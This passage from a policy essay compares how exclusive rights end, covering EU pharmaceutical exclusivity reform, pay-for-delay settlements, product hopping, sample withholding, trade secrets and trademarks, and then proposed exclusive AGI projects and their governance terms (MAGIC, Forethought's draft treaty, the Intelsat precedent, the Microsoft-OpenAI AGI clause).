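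The European Parliament gave final approval to the reform on 25 November 2026, according to Ora de Sibiu's *Parlamentul European a aprobat definitiv reforma farmaceutică a UE* (2026). It reduces the basic protection from ten years to nine, made up of eight years of data protection and one of market protection. The compromise text published by the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, lets a company regain the lost year in any of four ways:

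- The drug meets an unmet medical need, meaning that it treats a life-threatening or severely debilitating disease for which existing treatment is missing or inadequate, or clearly improves on that treatment.
- The company tests a new active ingredient against a relevant existing treatment, and applies for authorisation in the EU before anywhere else or within 90 days of its first application elsewhere.
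- It makes the same comparison and runs trials of the drug's efficacy in more than one EU country.
- It shows that such a comparison is impossible or inappropriate, and meets the conditions on both early application and trials in several countries.

A company that meets several of these conditions gets only one extra year for them. It can get another by developing a new use with a significant benefit, so the usual maximum is 8 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 11 years. For a drug authorised in year 12, this protection ends between year 21 and year 23. The SPC on the example drug lasts until year 25, so the reform doesn't affect when its generics arrive. The reform matters for drugs with weak patents or none, some of which will face generics a year earlier.

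The change is larger for rare diseases. The Council's text for the accompanying regulation gives most rare-disease drugs nine years of market exclusivity. Breakthrough drugs for conditions with no authorised medicine get eleven, and drugs approved on the basis of published literature get four. All rare-disease approvals for the same active ingredient share a single period, which starts with the first approval. Approval for each new rare disease adds one year, up to a total of two, if it comes at least two years before the exclusivity ends.

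Under these European rules, a drug approved for three rare diseases in years 12, 15 and 18 would have exclusivity for all of them until year 12 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 23. In the United States, exclusivity would end in year 19 for the first use and year 25 for the last. The European rule gives longer protection for the first use but prevents a company from starting a new full period with every approval. Taylor Wessing's *The 2026 Pharma Package* points out that regulators may also assess copies during the last two years of exclusivity, which lets generics enter as soon as it ends.

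A company can also lose part of its protection. If a government issues a compulsory licence, which lets another manufacturer make a drug without the holder's consent, data and market protection no longer block that manufacturer. The protection is suspended only as far as the licence requires, and only where and while the licence is in force. A company that cannot supply enough of a rare-disease drug may also lose its exclusivity against a similar product. The European Commission had proposed six years of data protection, with two more for companies that supplied their drug throughout the countries where it was authorised. The compromise text dropped that condition and restored the full eight years.

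The reform's most unusual reward is for a company that develops a priority antimicrobial, such as an antibiotic against resistant infections. The company receives a voucher for an extra year of data protection, which it may use on another drug or sell. Arthur Cox's *Movement on the Pharma Package* explains that a company must use the voucher in the fifth or sixth year of a drug's data protection, and can't use it on a drug whose annual sales exceeded €490 million in any of its first four years. This sales cap limits the cost to health services less than it seems to, because a drug that starts slowly may sell far more by the year the voucher adds.

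Companies will operate under the old rules for some time. According to HSF Kramer (2026), the new regulation applies 24 months after it enters into force, and governments have the same period to put the accompanying directive into national law. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that drugs whose makers apply before the new system starts keep the old periods. A company that applies in 2028 and wins authorisation in 2029 could therefore have 8+2+1 protection until 2040. EFPIA, the drug companies' association, wanted more. Fierce Pharma's *European legislators reach agreement on sweeping overhaul to pharma policies* quotes a December 2025 press release in which EFPIA called the legislation "not strong enough to move the needle".

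### Paying for trials that patents do not reward

The best argument for regulatory exclusivity is that a patent rewards an invention, while much of the cost of a medicine comes from proving that it works. A compound that a scientist published years before anyone tested it may be impossible to patent. In *Unpatentable Drugs and the Standards of Patentability* (2009), Benjamin Roin argued that companies abandon promising drugs whose patents look weak, so patients never learn whether those drugs would have helped. If the exclusivity starts at approval, long trials also don't use up its term.

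Congress had a similar reason for giving biologics twelve years of exclusivity. A biosimilar only has to be a close copy, so it might avoid the original maker's patents and still rely on that company's trials. The Federal Trade Commission argued in 2009 that such a long period was unnecessary, because patents and the cost of making a biosimilar would protect the original company enough. The Humira settlements support that view for a heavily patented bestseller, but provide little evidence about a biologic with weak patents.

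Exclusivity can also make the public pay far more than a trial is worth. Doctors had used colchicine for gout for generations when the FDA approved a branded version, Colcrys, in 2009. Its maker had tested the drug in a week-long gout trial with fewer than 200 patients and received three years of exclusivity for that use, along with seven for a rare inherited fever. *Incentives for Drug Development* (Kesselheim and Solomon, 2010) reports that the price rose from $0.09 to $4.85 a pill. The trial provided useful evidence about safer doses, but a public grant could probably have funded it for a small fraction of what the exclusivity cost the public.

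These exclusivity periods are a poor way to pay for research on a drug that already has approved generics. A company that proves a new use for a cheap old pill may get three years of exclusivity in the United States, but doctors can still prescribe the existing generic for that use. Europe's reform, which offers four years of data protection for some new uses of old drugs, has the same weakness. Companies therefore have more reason to test a new formulation of an old ingredient that pharmacists cannot replace with the cheap pill, even when the old pill would work just as well.

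## How do holders keep rivals out without a new right?

A holder can also delay competition without a new statute, patent or exclusivity. It may pay a challenger, withdraw the old version of a product, refuse to sell samples or keep its manufacturing methods secret. No patent office or drug regulator has to approve these steps, so any limit on them comes from courts and legislatures, usually after the delay has begun.

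### Paying a challenger to enter later

A monopolist usually earns more than two competing firms would earn together, because competition lowers the price. Under competition, most of the difference goes to buyers. If the monopolist and its rival agree not to compete, they can keep that money and divide it.

Suppose a brand company earns $100 million a year from a drug whose patent has ten years left. If a generic entered the market, the brand company would earn $30 million a year and the generic maker $20 million. Each side has an even chance of winning their patent lawsuit. The table shows profits over the ten years, ignoring interest and legal costs.

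| Outcome | Brand company | Generic maker | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand company wins | $1,000m | $0 | $1,000m |
| Generic maker wins | $300m | $200m | $500m |
| Average result of litigation | $650m | $100m | $750m |
| Settlement: entry after 5 years, no payment | $650m | $100m | $750m |
| Settlement: no entry, brand pays $200m | $800m | $200m | $1,000m |

The settlement without a payment gives both companies what they could expect from the lawsuit and gives buyers five years of lower prices. With the payment, the brand company gains another $150 million and the generic maker earns as much as if it had won in court, but buyers get no competition until the patent expires.

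*Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc* (Breyer, 2013) describes a settlement of this type over AndroGel, a testosterone gel made by Solvay. Actavis was the first company to challenge the patent. Paddock followed, and a third company, Par, shared Paddock's legal costs. In 2006 all three settled. Actavis agreed to stay off the market until 31 August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and the others made similar promises. Solvay agreed to pay $12 million to Paddock, $60 million to Par and an estimated $19–30 million a year for nine years to Actavis. The companies said the money was for services such as promoting AndroGel to urologists, but the FTC alleged these services had little value.

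A brand company might hesitate to pay one challenger to settle if that would attract ten more. American drug law reduces this risk, because only the first to file can earn 180 days without other generic competitors, and a later challenger faces its own thirty-month stay. Until 1998, a challenger had to win in court to get the 180 days. Grabowski and colleagues report that only three applicants qualified between 1984 and 1998, but more than 60 applications did in the next five years, after the FDA began granting the 180 days to companies that settled. A generic maker could then settle and still keep those 180 days, the most profitable part of its challenge.

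The lower courts had dismissed the FTC's case because Solvay's patent, if valid, would have kept the generics out until 2021 anyway. The Supreme Court revived the case by five votes to three. Breyer reasoned that an invalid patent gives no right to exclude rivals, and that Solvay had paid to avoid finding out whether its patent was valid. A court would not have to decide whether the patent was valid, because a large payment that the companies cannot explain suggests that the patent holder doubted its validity. But he refused to presume that every payment is illegal, because a payment might reflect saved legal costs or a fair price for real services. Courts must therefore weigh the circumstances of each case.

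Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that a patent holder who stays within its patent's term has no more monopoly power than the patent office gave it. He predicted that the new rule would discourage settlements. Breyer is more persuasive on the first point, because a patent that may well fail in court is worth less than one that is certain to be upheld, and buyers should benefit from that difference. The companies could still settle by agreeing on an earlier entry date. But Roberts was right that the Court's test would be hard to apply. The FTC sued in 2009, and the case took ten years to end in a settlement.

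Obvious payments became less common. The FTC counted 40 settlements that might involve payment for delay in the 2012 financial year and 14 in 2015. Companies also tried less direct forms of payment, such as a promise not to compete with the first challenger during its 180 days. The brand company is allowed to sell an unbranded version of its own drug in that period, which takes sales from the challenger. Promising not to can therefore be worth a great deal, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that such a promise can count as a payment. By 2024, plaintiffs had filed or revived more than 30 antitrust cases under the Supreme Court's decision, according to Global Competition Review's *FTC v Actavis and pricing practices spearhead rise in US pharmaceutical antitrust* (2024).

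Generic companies argue that settlements speed up competition. Their trade group, the Association for Accessible Medicines (2025), published a study of 84 drugs with settlements and early entry, which found that copies went on sale an average of 64 months before the patents expired. The IQVIA Institute carried out the research for the group, according to Karst (2025) in *New Report on Patent Litigation Settlements Says that they are Critically Necessary*.

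Comparing the entry date with the expiry date cannot show that a settlement helped buyers. The AndroGel agreement allowed entry 65 months before expiry, so it would look slightly better than average, although the FTC considered it illegal. The relevant test is whether generics entered earlier than they could have expected to if the companies had kept litigating or had settled without a payment. Most settlements probably do better on that test than AndroGel's, since Grabowski and colleagues note that a minority include payments.

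Since *Actavis*, a patent holder may negotiate when a rival enters the market, but it may not pay the rival a large share of its monopoly profits to enter later unless it can justify the payment. The Seventh Circuit accepted AbbVie's Humira settlements because AbbVie had offered rivals entry dates rather than money.

### Moving patients before the generics arrive

An American pharmacist can usually replace a brand-name drug with its generic without asking the doctor, and some states require it. Generic makers get most of their sales this way, since they rarely advertise to doctors. But in most states the generic must have the same strength and dosage form as the prescribed drug. If the brand-name maker gets doctors to move their patients from a twice-daily tablet to a once-daily capsule, the pharmacist can't substitute a generic of the old tablet. Lawyers call this tactic product hopping.

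The Second Circuit's *State of New York v. Actavis* (2015) was the first appeals court decision on whether this can break antitrust law. The case concerned Namenda, a drug for moderate to severe Alzheimer's disease with sales of about $1.5 billion a year. Its maker, Forest, belonged by then to Actavis, which had earlier challenged AndroGel. The twice-daily version, Namenda IR, had already received patent term restoration and the six-month paediatric reward, and generics were due in July 2015. Patents on the once-daily version, Namenda XR, lasted until 2029.

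Forest began selling XR in July 2013, promoted it heavily, priced it below IR and stopped marketing the older drug. Forest expected this "soft switch", as the court called it, to move only 30 per cent of patients to XR before the generics arrived. In February 2014 the company announced that it would stop selling IR that August, and it asked the Medicare agency to stop health plans from covering IR. It expected this hard switch to move 80 to 100 per cent of patients. At the prices of the time, the difference between 30 and 80 per cent was worth about $750 million in annual sales.

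An executive told investors that after a hard switch "it's very difficult for the generics then to reverse-commute back". A patient would need a new prescription to return to the old drug, and doctors and carers are reluctant to change the routine of someone with advanced Alzheimer's disease.

New York sued in September 2014. Forest then arranged for a mail-order pharmacy to supply IR to patients whose doctors certified they needed it, but expected fewer than 3 per cent of users to qualify. A trial judge ordered Forest to keep selling IR on its usual terms until thirty days after the generics arrived, and the Second Circuit upheld the order in May 2015.

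The appeals court accepted that a monopolist may introduce a new product and that withdrawing an old one is not illegal in itself. Forest's conduct was probably illegal because doing both forced patients to switch before they could choose a cheap generic. The company argued that its patents gave it the right to stop selling one drug and promote the other. The court answered that each patent gave it a temporary monopoly on one drug, not a right to use the second patent to prolong the monopoly on both. It also noted that Forest was willing to give up IR sales worth about $1.5 billion a year, which made little sense unless doing so kept generics out.

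Other courts had ruled for the drug companies in cases with different facts. AstraZeneca introduced Nexium, a successor to its heartburn drug Prilosec, but kept selling Prilosec. In 2008 a judge found that it had therefore added a choice instead of removing one. In a case about the acne drug Doryx, generics had already entered when the maker changed its product, and a trial judge ruled in April 2015 that doctors could still prescribe them. An appeals court upheld that ruling in 2016, partly because the maker had no monopoly to protect, since patients could use many other acne treatments. Forest, by contrast, owned the only two drugs of their type on the market.

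These decisions are fairly consistent, but they leave companies a lot of freedom. A company may persuade as many patients as it can to switch, as long as it keeps the old version on the market until generics arrive. Forest received approval for XR in June 2010 but waited three years to start selling it. A company that starts earlier has more time to persuade patients, and the Namenda ruling does not prevent this.

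### Withholding samples

A generic maker has to compare its copy with the original drug, so it needs samples, which it normally buys from a wholesaler. A brand company can block these purchases by selling only through a few pharmacies and forbidding them to supply competitors.

Daraprim, a decades-old treatment for a parasitic infection, had no patents left when Martin Shkreli's company bought it in 2015 and raised its price from $17.50 to $750 a tablet. The company restricted who could buy the drug and signed exclusive contracts with suppliers of the active ingredient. The FTC and New York sued in January 2020. In January 2022 a federal judge found that the scheme had illegally delayed generics, ordered Shkreli to pay $64.6 million and banned him from the drug industry for life.

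Such cases are hard to win when the company has a plausible reason to refuse. American antitrust law rarely requires a firm to sell to its rivals, and the FDA restricts the distribution of some dangerous drugs. The Congressional Research Service's *The CREATES Act of 2019 and Lowering Drug Prices* explains that these restrictions can include certifying prescribers and monitoring patients. Some brand companies claimed that the restrictions prevented them from selling samples. The FDA could not easily tell a real safety concern from an excuse, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Improving Generic and Biosimilar Developer Access to Brand Pharmaceutical Samples* (2017). The FDA referred complaints to the FTC, which filed briefs in lawsuits between the companies.

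Congress solved much of this problem with the CREATES Act of December 2019. Its central provision lets a developer sue a brand company that refuses to sell it samples (FDA, *Access to Product Samples*). Under the procedure described in Coleman's *The CREATES Act and Covered Product Authorizations*, the developer writes to a named officer of the brand company, which then has 31 days to deliver enough of the drug for testing, at no more than the wholesale price and without extra conditions. If the FDA restricts the drug's distribution, the developer must first show the agency that its tests will be as safe as use under those restrictions. The agency has 120 days to decide, so a request for a restricted drug can take 151 days even if nothing goes wrong.

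A brand company can defend itself by proving that it had no stock, that wholesalers were free to sell the drug to the developer, or that the developer ignored a timely offer. If the developer wins, the court must order the sale and award legal costs. The court can also impose a payment large enough to deter other refusals, up to the drug's revenue during the delay. If a drug earns $1 million a day and the samples arrive 200 days late, the payment can reach $200 million. Each day without samples might postpone the generic by about a day, so a penalty near the maximum would cancel most of what the company gained from the delay.

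LSIPR's *CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics* objects that the generic developer decides how much of the drug it needs and could keep asking for more. The statute does leave this gap, but the developer has to pay for every pill, so it has little reason to order more than it can use.

The FDA has issued 60 authorisations for restricted drugs since the Act and refused only two, according to Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline*. Developers are therefore using the procedure, but these figures don't cover how many received their samples or brought a generic to market sooner. Few lawsuits appear to have followed, perhaps because the threat of a large penalty made brand companies cooperate, or because generic makers found it easier to negotiate than to sue. The two companies may also dispute the shared safety programme they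 are generally expected to run for a restricted drug, although the FDA can waive this requirement.

A court had to find an illegal scheme before it could act against Shkreli. Under the CREATES Act, a developer needs to prove only that it asked properly for samples and did not get them, which is much easier.

### Secret know-how

Patents and copyrights expire, but a trade secret can last as long as the information stays secret. Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It prohibits theft and breach of confidence, but allows rivals to work out the secret independently or by studying a product they have bought.

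Premarin, a hormone drug for menopause symptoms, went on sale in 1942. Its maker, Wyeth, now part of Pfizer, extracted a mixture of oestrogens from the urine of pregnant mares. The patents expired decades ago, but the FDA has only now approved a generic. The Cancer Letter's *Premarin's 84-year hold on the market ends as FDA approves a generic* (2026) credits trade secrets with helping to hold off generic competition. RAPS's *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies* reports that the generic is the first the FDA has approved for hormone replacement therapy in more than 30 years. Its maker, Ingenus, now sells it across the United States in all five approved strengths, according to Chain Drug Review's *Ingenus launches first FDA-approved generic for Premarin tablets*.

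Regulation and secrecy together protected Premarin. In 1997 the FDA refused to approve synthetic copies because scientists had not fully established which components of the mixture made it work. Wyeth kept its extraction process secret, so a rival had to find its own way to extract the same mixture from mares' urine. Natural Biologics tried to extract it in the 1990s with help from a retired Wyeth scientist. Wyeth sued, and in 2005 an appeals court upheld an order permanently barring Natural Biologics from making oestrogens from mares' urine at all. Wyeth won this exclusion long after any patent could have provided it.

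The FDA still expects a great deal of anyone who copies this mixture. Under draft guidance from the FDA (2024), revised in November 2025, a company copying a vaginal cream that contains it must first show that its active ingredient is the same, and then show through tests in people that the cream delivers it in the same way.

Biologics pose a similar problem on a larger scale. The finished drug can be affected by the genetic make-up, food and temperature of the cells that make it, and by how the company purifies it. A biosimilar company can buy the drug and analyse it, but has to develop its own cells and process by experiment. In *Manufacturing Barriers to Biologics Competition and Innovation* (2016), the law professors Nicholson Price and Arti Rai argued that manufacturing secrecy is a main reason biosimilars bring limited savings, and that it can keep rivals out indefinitely. They pointed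 out that companies already give the FDA much of this information in their applications, which the agency must keep confidential. They proposed rewarding companies for disclosing it.

They are persuasive about the cost of entry but probably overstate how often secrecy prevents it. Patents rather than secrecy kept an approved biosimilar of Humira off the American market. Secrecy probably matters more for biologics with smaller sales, since few companies will spend heavily to rediscover a process if sales won't cover the expense.

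Patent law is supposed to prevent this by requiring the inventor to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. But a company files its main patent early, often before it has built a factory. The patent may describe an antibody and a laboratory method that produces a few milligrams of it. The patent does not have to include what the company learns over the next ten years about reliably producing the antibody by the kilogram.

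An inventor must also describe the best method they know at the time of filing, but since 2011 no court can invalidate an American patent for leaving it out. Some knowledge is hard to write down, such as how an experienced engineer recognises that a batch of cells is failing. A rival who follows the patent may therefore make a version of the drug that doesn't match the original closely enough for the regulator.

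Courts have tolerated secrecy more than payments or forced switches. In *Kewanee Oil v Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may protect trade secrets even when the owner could have applied for a patent. It reasoned that trade secret law gives weaker protection than a patent because it doesn't prevent independent discovery. That reasoning holds for a process that a competent rival could rediscover in a year or two, but it is much less reassuring for one that kept most competitors out for decades.

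### Trademarks on expired products

James Watt's firm kept many customers after 1800 because buyers trusted it. Trademark law protects this kind of reputation by stopping rivals from using a name or symbol in a way that confuses buyers about who made a product. A trademark can last as long as its owner uses it, so holders have tried to use trademarks to prevent copying after a patent or copyright ends.

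The Supreme Court set the main limit in *Kellogg v National Biscuit* (1938). National Biscuit had taken over the business of shredded wheat's inventor, whose basic patent had expired in 1912. It sued to stop Kellogg from selling a similar pillow-shaped cereal under the name "shredded wheat". The Court held that the name simply described the product, so anyone who could make the product could also use the name. Kellogg could also copy the shape, because another shape would have cost more and made a worse biscuit. Kellogg only had to take reasonable care that buyers knew which company had made the cereal, and putting its own name on the box helped show them.

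*Dastar v Twentieth Century Fox* (2003) applied a similar limit to copyright. Fox had let the copyright lapse on a 1949 television series about the Second World War. Dastar edited a copy of the series and sold it on video as its own product without crediting Fox. Fox argued that this misled buyers about where the work came from. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the "origin" of a video under trademark law is the company that produced the tapes, not the author of what is on them. Otherwise, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote, trademark law would create "a species of mutant copyright law". Fox eventually won on copyright grounds because the series was based on Dwight Eisenhower's wartime memoir, which was still protected.

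Since 2024 anyone has been free to copy *Steamboat Willie* or put the 1928 Mickey Mouse in a new story, but Disney keeps its trademarks in his name and image. It has also used a clip from *Steamboat Willie* as a logo at the start of its animated films since 2007. Under *Kellogg* and *Dastar*, these trademarks should not stop anyone from selling a new Mickey cartoon that clearly names its own maker, but Disney can use them to keep a company from putting him on a lunch box in a way that suggests Disney made or approved it.

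Many uses fall between these examples, and an uncertain user may give up without a lawsuit. In September 2025 the law firm Morgan & Morgan asked a federal court in Florida to confirm that it could use *Steamboat Willie* in an advertisement, after Disney declined to say whether it would object. A small publisher that wants to print a Mickey Mouse T-shirt probably can't afford such a lawsuit.

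## When would an exclusive AGI right end, on the terms written so far?

No government has given anyone an exclusive right to build AGI, so no statute or patent sets an expiry date for one. The closest equivalents are proposals for an international project that would hold such a right, and a contract that gave Microsoft exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI arrived. The proposals give detailed reasons for creating the right, but much less detail about how it would end.

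### MAGIC, a monopoly without an end date

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) was an early proposal for a treaty that would create one highly secure research centre, MAGIC, and make it illegal for anyone else to develop advanced AI. The ban would apply to any model whose training exceeded a computing limit, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Cloud companies would have to block larger training runs, and member states would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed outside the treaty or broke it.

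Hausenloy and colleagues wanted a monopoly for safety reasons. Inspecting a finished system may be too late if it becomes dangerous during training. A developer that spends time and money on a safer design can also lose to a competitor that doesn't. A sole developer could begin with models no more capable than existing ones and build stronger ones only after proving those safe. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait. They conceded that a single centre might slow safety research, since a variety of groups would probably make faster progress, and suggested a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a possible compromise.

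A companion policy paper, *Taking control* (2023), also tasks MAGIC with preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally, so the holder of the exclusive right would help enforce that right.

The MAGIC proposal has no end date, perhaps because its monopoly is meant to guard against badly designed AI, and that danger does not shrink on a schedule. A legislature can guess how many years of reward an inventor needs, but any fixed term for MAGIC would be arbitrary. The exclusive right could instead end once other developers were able to build AGI safely, but the proposal contains no test for that. The ban might even widen over time, because Hausenloy and colleagues wanted to lower the computing limit as algorithms became more efficient.

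Member states would share the discoveries and the economic gains, which addresses part of the usual complaint against monopolies, but sharing would not by itself permit them to compete with the monopolist. As a precedent, the proposal cites TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which it credits with giving poorer countries access to medicines that richer ones had developed. But TRIPS also required India to grant patents on medicines.

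### Forethought's interim treaty

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, is much more specific and includes a draft treaty in plain English. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents most of this work as unfinished research that Forethought does not plan to continue, and the paper itself says that many of the draft's details are probably wrong. The draft is not a finished legal text, but it is detailed enough to show what happens when somebody tries to write down an end date.

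The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would set up a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Members would need the project's permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit suggested for MAGIC, and the project could change its limit. It would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Non-members that respected the limit would get a share of the profits and restricted access to the models, while those that ignored it would lose all trade related to AI.

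Forethought wants "at least a short-term monopoly", mainly to gain time during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems make AI research extremely fast. A developer with no close rival could then pause for a few months, release helpful applications before dangerous ones, and more easily prevent the theft of its models. The author admits that a monopoly could also concentrate power and slow innovation, and is only tentatively in favour of the project.

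The treaty would be an interim arrangement. Its members would have to make "definitive arrangements" within five years of AGI's arrival or in 2045, whichever came first. If AGI arrived in 2030, for example, the deadline would be 2035. If it had not arrived by 2040, the deadline would be 2045 regardless of when it came. The fixed date is the best part of the clause, because nobody could push the deadline past 2045 by refusing to admit that AGI had arrived.

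This deadline applies to how the members govern the project, not to the project's monopoly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the reason for having one. If AI progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI could gain enough of an advantage over everyone else to become a world government in practice. Designing a good world government is very hard, and people would do it better after more thought and with help from AGI, so the first arrangement should not be permanent. That is a sensible argument for revising the voting rules later. It does not imply that anyone else should be free to build AGI afterwards, and the draft does not require the definitive arrangements to allow it.

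### Deciding when AGI has arrived

The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people can do, at any level of expertise, and more cheaply than the people who now do them. A system that matched every human expert but cost more to run would not qualify. The definition also isn't limited to mental work, so if "tasks" includes nursing and plumbing, AGI would arrive only with cheap and capable robots, perhaps years after software had overtaken most office workers.

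An expert committee would settle the date "if necessary". The draft contains no rule about who appoints the experts, who may ask them for a decision or how quickly they must answer. Choosing the committee is not on the draft's list of major decisions that need a two-thirds vote. All other decisions need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold on its own. The United States, which has the most to lose from an early finding that AGI had arrived, could therefore choose the experts itself, unless the members read the list more broadly than it is written.

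### Who could block a replacement

Votes in the project depend on equity, which the draft divides as follows.

| Owner | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies |

Amending the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes. Even if every share outside the United States carried a vote, and all those votes went to new terms, they would total only 48 per cent, so the United States could block any amendment alone. The other members could write a new treaty instead, but unless the United States signed it, they would be leaving the project that owns the models.

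In the draft's summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, but the treaty text leaves this condition out. The difference does not affect the American veto, but it does affect how much the allies could stop.

Companies' shares carry no votes, and it is unclear from the draft whether they would still count towards the total when two-thirds is calculated. If companies bought all of the last 23 per cent and their shares were excluded, only 77 per cent of the equity would count, and the United States would hold 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5 per cent of the votes, just over two-thirds. It could then amend the treaty alone, including the deadline, under the treaty text, but would still need five other founders under the summary's rule. If the companies' shares were included, the United States would need nearly 15 points from others, and the other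 eight founders have exactly 15 between them.

The draft also has no provision for the deadline passing without agreement. The ban on outside training might then lapse, but the interim terms seem more likely to continue, because no clause ends the treaty or releases members from the training limit. Enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision, so the United States could also block an attempt to enforce the deadline.

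A patent holder who wants a longer term has to persuade someone to grant it, but under the draft treaty the largest owner gets more time by refusing to agree to a change, because the members who want the change have to win the vote.

Forethought accepted American control deliberately. It expects that the realistic alternative is the United States building AGI without giving its allies any say, and it pitches the project to Washington as a way to entrench American dominance in AI. The United States might never sign a draft with a stronger end date. The plan is also meant to give the allies some physical power. Half of the computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would also divide an encrypted copy of its models among the founders, so that using the models required the consent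 of two-thirds of them. Four founders could then block that use regardless of the votes. But the switches and the divided models appear only in the summary, and the author is unsure whether the encryption is technically feasible.

### How Intelsat replaced its interim terms

The United States also had a veto in Intelsat but still gave up its majority, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements for a single global satellite system. The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that Congress had created two years earlier, managed the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and under these agreements could never fall below 50.5 per cent, however many countries joined. Important decisions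 needed a further 12.5 per cent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. After sixty days of deadlock, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 per cent, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. The interim agreements required its governing committee to report on options for a permanent structure and the American government to convene negotiations. The committee reported in December 1968, and the first conference opened in February 1969. A second conference in 1970 produced no final text, but Japan and Australia offered a compromise that a working group turned into a draft. Delegates agreed on the text in May 1971. Two-thirds of the members had signed by December 1972, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973, four years after the talks began.

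The new agreements capped the American share of votes at 40 per cent, regardless of how much the United States used the system. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979. The agreements also created a procedure for countries to set up separate satellite systems, which the United States had wanted to keep prohibiting.

The AGI draft includes an interim period modeled on Intelsat's but omits most of what made the Intelsat renegotiation happen. It requires no report on the alternatives, names no government that must call a conference and sets no conditions for the final arrangements. The Intelsat agreements required their final arrangements to be open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and let every party help determine policy.

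They had also required the new arrangements to keep the principle of a single global system. Intelsat's near-monopoly on international satellite communications therefore survived the renegotiation and lasted for more than a decade. France and Germany launched a regional satellite on an American rocket in 1974, and a European regional system began operating in 1982. President Reagan let American companies compete with Intelsat in 1984, and a transatlantic fibre-optic cable followed in 1988. The interim terms lasted eight and a half years, but American companies could not enter the market until twenty years after the original agreement.

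### Why the United States gave ground

The Americans had traded later influence for speed and early control. In 1964 they wanted a quick success in the space race, and they wanted Intelsat to exist before telephone companies laid new Atlantic cables or AT&T built a network that served only rich countries. The Europeans lacked the technology to build a rival system. They accepted American control for a few years in exchange for a promise to renegotiate, and both sides expected the American lead to have shrunk by the time they did. By 1969 the United States had already made the choice it cared about most, to use geostationary satellites. These stay above one point on the Earth and need simpler ground stations, so they suited developing countries.

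The United States also needed other countries' cooperation throughout. Foreign governments had to build or permit ground stations, and an international body, in which each nation had one vote, allocated the radio frequencies. One purpose of Intelsat was to win friends during the Cold War, and forcing terms on the other members would have defeated that purpose.

Forethought notes that American negotiators still tried to make the interim period last as long as possible, to profit from their technological monopoly while they had it. They made concessions because they had promised to, because they had already obtained much of what they wanted, and because they expected their bargaining position to weaken over time.

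The last of these reasons might apply in reverse to AGI. If the first project gained the overwhelming advantage that Forethought describes, its largest owner would be stronger five years after AGI than when it signed the treaty, and would still have its most important choices to make, such as how to use systems far more capable than people. The report on Intelsat acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing.

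The allies would start with more bargaining power than the Europeans had in 1964. The Dutch company ASML makes equipment that no chip manufacturer can currently replace, and many of the best AI researchers are not American. But this leverage is greatest before AGI exists, and it would weaken once the United States owned enough chips or could make its own. With a deadline of five years after AGI, the allies would therefore be negotiating when they are likely to have the least to offer. Forethought's reason for waiting is that people will design better institutions with AGI's help, and that benefit has to be weighed against the allies' weaker position. If progress were slow, waiting would put the allies at much less of a disadvantage, because they and rivals would have time to catch up.

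Another paper in the Forethought series proposes holding talks earlier. Once AI crossed agreed thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. Negotiations would then start before the leader had pulled far ahead, but one month is short compared with the more than two years Intelsat's members needed to agree on a text about satellites.

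### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it rights to that one developer's technology, not the sole right to build AGI, and OpenAI's rivals were free to compete. The contract is still useful evidence because, for about seven years, it tied valuable rights to the arrival of AGI, and the two companies had to decide what would count as AGI.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause's wording changed. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition that leaves much open to dispute.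 In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only once its systems could earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

A profit test is easier to check than the charter's definition, but it doesn't measure what a system can do. A popular chatbot could earn $100 billion without being able to do most jobs, and a system that could do most jobs might earn much less if competitors forced its price down.

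OpenAI would gain if AGI arrived early, because it would get its technology back, while Microsoft would gain if AGI arrived late. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon. The danger in Forethought's draft is instead that the United States would deny that AGI had arrived, since it would have a reason to do so and enough votes to choose the judges.

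OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms in October 2025 and again in April 2026. The table combines their statements from both years (OpenAI, 2025, 2026; Microsoft, 2025, 2026). Azure is Microsoft's cloud service.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Is the licence exclusive? | Yes, until AGI | No |
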